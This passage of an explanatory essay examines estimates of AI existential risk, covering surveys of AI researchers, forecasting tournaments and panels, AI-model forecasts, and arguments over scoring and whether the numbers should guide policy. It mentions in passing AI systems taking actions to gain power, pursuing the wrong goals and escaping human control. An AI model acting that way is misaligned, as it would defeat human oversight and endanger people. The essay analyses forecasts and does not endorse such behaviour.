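A response rate of 15% is normal for a large survey of this kind, but it leaves the opinions of the other 85% unknown. On the general version, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among all the researchers contacted, the share would be about 9% if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, and about 94% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't work out the true share from the response rate.

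Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Women and people working in industry were each about two thirds as common among those who responded as among those who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. These gaps probably matter little for the extinction figures. Respondents in industry and universities had the same median of 5% on the direct questions. On the general version, 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, close to the figure for all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

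The comparison can't rule out that worried people of every age and employer were more willing to reply. Any such bias probably didn't come from an excess of people with a strong interest in the topic, since only 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Estimates can be very different among people who take part because of such an interest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of around 50% among people who came to a Harvard talk on AI and extinction, before the talk began.

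If the researchers who didn't reply were only half as likely as respondents to give extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, about a third of the whole group would still have done so. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the results, adds that non-response does less harm to comparisons between questions. A sample that is somewhat too pessimistic may still rank dangers in the right order.

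### What AI researchers are experts in

Even a survey with a perfect sample would only measure what AI researchers think. They know more than most people about how training shapes a system's behavior, which is directly relevant to Carlsmith's claim about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. But his later claims depend on how governments, companies and the public would respond to a damaging accident, and expertise in AI doesn't necessarily help predict that.

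Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and they cite evidence that specialists often forecast badly even in their own subjects. Many also know little about research on AI safety, and the least familiar tend to be the least concerned, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

Many AI researchers think public alarm about AI is partly a mistake. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, which people cite to justify that alarm, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research.

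Some narrower questions were closer to what researchers know, and the answers bear on whether a catastrophe would take few resources or be unintended. Respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. Respondents also rated eleven worrying scenarios, and 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Fewer said so about either of the two scenarios involving AI systems with the wrong goals. Researchers in 2023 therefore seem to have worried more about deliberate misuse than about a system pursuing its own goals. But the question didn't separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be.

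### Later surveys of researchers

A larger survey seems at first to contradict the one by AI Impacts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers around the world. Tech Brew (2025) puts the number at 4,260 and notes that they answered in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Of the respondents, 54% said AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% said it had more risks than benefits. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at about 4%, so non-response is a bigger problem for it than for the AI Impacts survey.

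The UCL team also asked "What worries you most about AI?" and let people reply in their own words. After sorting thousands of replies by hand, the researchers concluded that most of their colleagues were not concerned about an existential threat, as they explain in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

The question doesn't support that conclusion, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. Researchers can also expect more benefits than risks without thinking the worst outcome is negligible. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

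The UCL replies give some support to critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, who argue that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. They also object to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of humanity's main existential threats. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, helped fund the 2023 survey. If the direct questions did suggest the idea of extinction, the effect should be weaker in the general version, which mentioned extinction only as an example of one of five outcomes. The mean was much lower there, but the median was still 5%. Suggestion may therefore explain some of the very high answers, but not why the typical researcher takes the risk seriously.

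Opinion may have moved further by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. In the UCL survey, about 40% opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it.

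These figures come from different questions, so they don't establish a steady rise. Someone who is happy with the present pace could oppose going as fast as possible without wanting anyone to slow down. To establish a trend, researchers would have to ask similar samples the same question over several years. A preference for slowing down also doesn't show how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might want to stop because so many lives are at stake, while someone who puts it at 20% might want to continue because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

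### How widespread the concern is

Grace and colleagues argue that concern about existential risk is "not limited to a small number of experts". Their evidence for this is much better than their evidence for any particular probability. On the general version of the question, 38% of 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 published AI researchers, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The views of non-respondents could not reduce that number, but they could change the share of all researchers who are concerned, so it remains uncertain whether the concern is widely held.

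Signed statements provide another minimum for how many insiders are concerned. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will rapidly outrun people's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. People sign statements for many reasons, and nobody had to give a probability. The signatories could also be mistaken, but there are too many of them to dismiss as a few eccentrics.

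Most Americans also want more caution. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Many of those who think AI is developing too fast may therefore be worried about their jobs rather than extinction.

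## What forecasting tournaments and panels found

The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey spent about 16 minutes on it, gave no reasons for their probabilities and were not rewarded for accuracy. In forecasting tournaments and panels, fewer people do more work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, has run the two largest on AI risk, a tournament in 2022 and a panel that began in 2025. For both, the institute defined events precisely and asked participants for written reasons. Participants in the tournament also argued with one another and were paid for accuracy.

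A resolution rule defines in advance exactly what will count as the event, which limits later disputes about whether it happened. In May and June 2026 the panel's members forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

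An event counts as a global catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In the 2022 tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Neither definition covers a permanent loss of power over AI systems without mass death, so none of the panel or tournament figures is a complete estimate of p(doom).

### Paying for accuracy

A reward for accuracy works only if forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. One common rule charges a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. Someone who believes the true chance is q expects a penalty of

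q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, so the expected penalty is lowest when p equals q. A person who believes 10% but announces 30%, perhaps to warn others, adds 0.04 to an expected penalty of 0.09.

Nobody could score forecasts after human extinction, and few forecasters will be alive in 2100. For questions that ran past 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. The hope is that people who reason well can also predict what other careful people will conclude. But participants can also score well simply by knowing the others.

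### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. They first made forecasts alone. Then they discussed them in teams containing only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and in the last stage they read another team's arguments. There were prizes for good written reasons. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

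| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by then was eight times as high. Only about 30 AI experts answered, so replacing a few of them could have changed their median noticeably. Both groups thought extinction was much less likely than a catastrophe that left survivors, which fits RAND's finding that the last few thousand people would be very hard to kill.

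In their written summaries, the teams discussed some of the same issues as RAND. Doubters stressed that remote populations would be hard to reach, and others replied that an attack might only have to succeed once. They also disagreed about whether people would hand critical infrastructure to AI for efficiency or refuse because the risk was obvious.

The gap remained after months of discussion. It was even wider in a later project that recruited people because they disagreed. The concerned group in that project put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

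Part of the gap came from different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (XPT stands for the tournament). After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor, or had changed the world about as profoundly. Among those who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts.

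The experts' figure was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The two groups disagreed partly about when advanced AI would arrive, but mostly about what it would do once it existed. The comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause and didn't define extinction exactly.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favor the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82%. Among the top fifth of experts it was 3%, a quarter of the figure for all the AI experts, but that group was just five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters beat experts at predicting others' answers only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing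 forecasts with one another, so their advantage may be weak evidence of who is right about AI.

The superforecasters gave AI risks low probabilities but still treated AI as a priority. They put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

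### How the short-range questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them measured AI progress. Three concerned scores on benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

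| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress because the questions weren't independent. All four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

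The experts also expected faster progress than occurred in two climate technologies. In 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. These were climate experts rather than AI experts, but the pattern suggests that the AI experts' forecasts may have been better only because people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress, and AI happened to advance quickly.

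The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

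The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to identify whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of any long-term risk. But most of the 38 questions were unrelated to AI, so participants who were right about AI may still have been more worried about it.

### The 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks a standing group of people new questions every few months and sometimes repeats old ones, which can show whether the group has changed its mind. LEAP's eighth wave was the first to repeat a summer 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

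The panel's experts are a broader group than the AI specialists of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in that wave, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, forecasters estimated the probability of catastrophe under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI. Its middle row, with no assumption about progress, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk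 Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow scenario behind the 2% figure describes only the years to 2030, so a forecaster could accept it and still expect superintelligence in 2060. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the risk from AI that never becomes more than an assistant.

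Worlds with rapid AI progress may differ from slow ones in other ways, such as having governments that are weaker or more hostile to each other, and some of the extra danger could come from those differences. The table therefore doesn't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk from 10% to 2%. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters did both attribute part of the extra danger to speed itself, writing that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

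Scenarios like these can confuse forecasters. An early account of the panel's results gave the slow scenario a 28% chance of coming true. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that experts had only judged which of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) would best match reality. An expert could choose a scenario as the closest of the three and still expect much of it to be wrong. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

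The panel thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a one in four chance that it will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

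A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, whereas a global catastrophe would have to kill about 16 million times as many, so forecasters can expect an event of the first size and doubt one of the second without contradicting themselves. The superforecasters' answer also makes it harder to dismiss their low 2022 figures as habitual optimism.

Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next. They less often mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents are unintended, so the panel thought the first serious harm could easily be one that nobody intended. But these answers were about the smaller event, and a global catastrophe could have quite different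 causes.

The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute calculated what share of each person's total risk was due to AI, and the median share was about two thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, the share partly measures how readily someone would blame AI for a war or an epidemic. Those who attributed a lower share to AI thought the other dangers were large enough on their own.

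Here too, the experts disagreed a great deal, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI systems the same kind of question. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard of weekly forecasts from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

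AIRO covers harms of several sizes from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned systems, as well as the loss of human control over the future. It measures smaller harms by deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could meet it. A global catastrophe still requires the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity.

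On 10 September, the four models' median forecast for a global catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times those of the human experts. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's.

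The institute also had the models forecast how the best AI system would score six months later on an index that combines many benchmarks. When each model assumed a score that was high relative to its own forecast, the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.67%. The human panel also associated faster progress with more danger.

The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting. But such tests can only use questions that resolve soon, so the models' record, like the superforecasters', doesn't cover long-range questions. The four models' forecasts also aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text and can read the same web pages, including the human panel's published results. AIRO is probably most useful for tracking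 changes, because the institute can repeat hundreds of questions every week without burdening human forecasters.

### Whether underestimating progress means underestimating danger

Forecasters missed more than the olympiad result. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, yet even his projections for the end of 2026, which continued existing trends, were too slow.

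Shorter-term forecasts have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 result on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other benchmarks were also fairly close, but the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

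The LEAP panel may also have been too cautious. In 2025, nearly all of its forecasts were much more modest than company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was close, as Murphy and colleagues noted. By Todd's scoring, those leaders have been only slightly too optimistic so far.

It is tempting to infer that people who underestimated AI progress must also be underestimating the risk of catastrophe. The inference needs a further premise, that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. LEAP's experts accept it, since they gave 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. Suppose one of them holds exactly those views and, for simplicity, considers only the two scenarios. With r for the probability of rapid progress, the overall risk by 2100 is

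10% × r + 2% × (1 − r).

If r, the probability of rapid progress, is 30%, the risk is 4.4%. Raising r to 70% makes the risk 7.6%, and raising it to 100% makes it only 10%. So a forecaster who has greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress should raise their risk estimate, but correcting that mistake alone can't bring it near Yudkowsky's figure. The limit is lower for the superforecasters of 2022, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% even if AI transformed the world by 2070.

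Going beyond those limits requires arguing that the conditional probabilities are also too low, and a record of underestimating benchmark scores doesn't establish that. Solving olympiad problems shows what a system can do, but not whether it would use such abilities against people or whether people could stop it. An unexpectedly capable AI system might be harder to control, but it might also be unexpectedly good at finding security flaws before attackers do, or at alignment research.

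In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated how language models' abilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Over 25 years, those rates would compound to about 7% and 31%.

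Most of the forecasters expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model appears to have done so by April 2025. By the specialists' own estimates, underestimating progress in this case meant underestimating the danger. Yet they also thought tighter safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%. Even when faster progress means more danger, how far to raise a risk estimate depends on what governments and companies do in the meantime.

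The tournament's climate questions count against the broader argument that forecasters who missed the speed of AI progress are biased against expecting dramatic change of any kind, including catastrophe. On those questions, the same groups expected too much change. Estimates of AI catastrophe also haven't risen with AI's abilities. The median AI expert in 2022 gave 12% by 2100, and the median LEAP expert in 2026 gave 5%, after four years of faster progress than most had predicted. The first group was tiny and the second includes many economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure isn't evidence that experts have become less worried. It does mean that the choice of who counts as an expert can affect the estimate more than four years of developments in AI.

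More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If Bostrom does, the superforecasters will again have been badly wrong about timing. Their own later answers imply that they should then raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, or somewhat more because AI would have arrived so early. They would still have no measured outcome for judging whether 1% was closer to the truth than the experts' 6%.

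## Whether the numbers deserve weight in decisions

Governments can't wait until 2100 to learn which forecasters were right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should leave forecasts of extinction out of policy altogether. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, but they think nobody can support any particular probability of extinction from AI well enough to justify a costly law.

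### What could support a probability

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think a forecaster could support such a number with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgment, but they argue that none of these can support an estimate of extinction from AI.

Past frequencies are most useful when the old cases closely resemble the new one. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, a difference the insurer can tolerate. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 was harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI resembles past events far less than the Greek case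 did. In their view, data on extinct animals and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. That may be too strong, but Freitas-Groff's priors from such cases differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

Theory works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one occurs. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to guess how much computing a human brain does and assume that a machine would need about as much to match it. Even if the guess were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control the machine.

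*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows how badly this kind of extrapolation can go wrong without reliable physics behind it. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to human extinction gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes it in the next 50 years. But the recorded death tolls spanned only about three powers of ten, and the extension covers another seven. If the curve bent down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. Data on deaths caused by AI is far scarcer and comes from systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

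The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ran from almost zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might produce. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A forecaster's good record on other questions adds little support. If someone who had correctly predicted many elections said that aliens were about to land, their election record wouldn't be enough reason to believe them.

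### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Even a forecaster with a long record is hard to check on unlikely events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of n comparable, independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% was correct, the probability of that result is

0.99ⁿ.

Statisticians often call a result surprising when its probability is below 5%. If independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, it takes 299 of them for seeing none happen to be surprising by that standard. It takes 2,995 events for forecasts of 0.1% and 29 for forecasts of 10%, or roughly 3 divided by the forecast probability.

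Drug regulators rely on the same arithmetic, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of 3. If none of the n patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. So a trial of 300 people with no heart attacks can't rule out a risk of just under 1%.

A medical trial can estimate the risk of a heart attack because its patients are fairly similar and researchers can count how many have one. Estimates of the risk of extinction from superintelligence can't be made this way, because there is no large set of comparable threats and no one would survive an extinction to record it.

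Surviving the arrival of superintelligence would be strong evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts of extinction, but only weak evidence against a 10% estimate like Hinton's. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 10%. They gave survival 99% and 90%, so survival would favor the first by a ratio of only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. If the second forecaster had instead said 99%, survival would favor the first by 99 to 1.

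Narayanan and Kapoor give a more dramatic example, in which two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score under the squared penalty described earlier, known as the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −ln(p) and p is the probability given to whatever happened, it would take about a hundred million.

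So many questions are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the exaggeration worsens the score only slightly. If ε is the 1% floor, the average penalty per question is ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or about 0.0000003, under the Brier score. Luck typically moves either score by about 0.3 per question. For luck to average out to less than the penalty takes roughly (0.3 ÷ 0.000025)² questions under the logarithmic score, or about 140 million.

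A tester could detect some forecasters who systematically overestimate rare risks by asking only about unlikely events. A few hundred questions would expose someone who gives one-in-a-million risks a probability of 1%, but it would take about 30,000 to expose someone who gives them 1 in 10,000. The conclusion that nobody could ever detect such a forecaster goes too far, because it depends on spreading the questions evenly across likely and unlikely events. Still, a forecaster who did well on bank failures and volcanic eruptions might be wrong about superintelligence.

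Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range. But the rule rewards reporting the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9% does best by reporting 5%. They suggest that a median might better express what such a person believes. But the mean is the right number for decisions, for the same reason it was the right average of Bates's simulations, so this incentive doesn't inflate the risk.

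### Why the estimates vary so much

In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Estimates can vary this much partly because probabilities have no natural limits except 0 and 1. Someone who has no idea of Tanzania's population can still rule out 20 billion, because no country is that big, and 10,000, because they would have heard if it were that small. A guess at the probability of extinction has no similar limits, so it can be wrong by a factor of a million.

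Trying to be modest can also lead to a badly wrong estimate. In another of titotal's examples, someone asks Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed feels that 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

Reasoning in steps can also make an estimate too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But success at one stage probably made success at the next more likely. Carlsmith tried to avoid this problem of correlated steps. Forecasters also copy one another. If a prominent thinker says 5%, others may settle near that figure until it looks like the moderate view.

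titotal concludes that the estimates confuse people more than they inform them. But Ed's mistake raises an estimate and Silver's lowers it, so a list of such mistakes doesn't show whether the usual figures are too high or too low. Nor does all of the spread matter. Nobody would act differently on learning that a risk was 1 in 100 billion and not 1 in 10 billion, whereas the difference between 0.1% and 10% could decide whether a government halts an industry.

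The Cosmos Institute is more worried that audiences will mistake a degree of belief for a measured probability. CNBC's viewers may have done so when the chief strategist of a large investment research firm told them there was a 50/50 chance that AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. The institute compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put a patient's risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. A patient who heard such different estimates would doubt the doctors before concluding that the case was merely difficult.

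Officials also have trouble interpreting the figures. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have called her an optimist only if her estimate had been about a thousand times lower. They say that experts put numbers on vague fears, and that policymakers then take only a vague fear from the numbers.

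The Cosmos Institute says defenders of p(doom) should either treat the number as rough shorthand and stop multiplying it by billions of lives, or hold it to the standards for a serious input to policy. To meet those standards, the institute says, the number must be one that observations could prove wrong.

### In defense of giving a number

People who avoid numbers have to describe probabilities in words, which are often worse. Tetlock told a conference panel that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander points out that it is "very unlikely" both that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though the second would require overturning known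 physics.

Alexander also denies that giving a percentage implies having good evidence for it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased when you don't know which way. You know much more about the first coin, but the 50% describes only how likely heads is compared with tails. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an estimate can ask. This is a good answer to the charge of false precision, but it helps less with the CNBC viewers, who couldn't ask about the evidence.

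For some purposes, accuracy hardly matters. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people who work at AI companies for their p(doom) as a way to start a conversation. If the answer is below 1%, the conversation can be about whether there is a danger at all, and if it is 80%, about what to do. The writer's own figure is about 80%, with a warning that it is badly calibrated. Such a number can help locate a disagreement, but a finance ministry should not use it in its calculations.

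Discarding the numbers doesn't make the risk small. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander calls it a fallacy to conclude from total uncertainty that things will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of fire or the printing press, and that we should go ahead with it. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, Alexander argues, we would have no idea what would happen, but we would be foolish to relax.

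Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance also wouldn't show that the starship is safe, since nothing makes the items equally likely. The same objection applies to Alexander's rule that someone completely ignorant about a claim should give it 50%. Treating the possible outcomes as equally likely gives extinction one half if the outcomes are that humanity dies or survives, but one third if they are that humanity dies, survives without power or survives in charge. Ignorance alone therefore supports neither a high estimate nor a low one. Alexander doesn't think anyone is that ignorant about AI, so his figure of 33% rests on other arguments.

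### The probability implied by a decision

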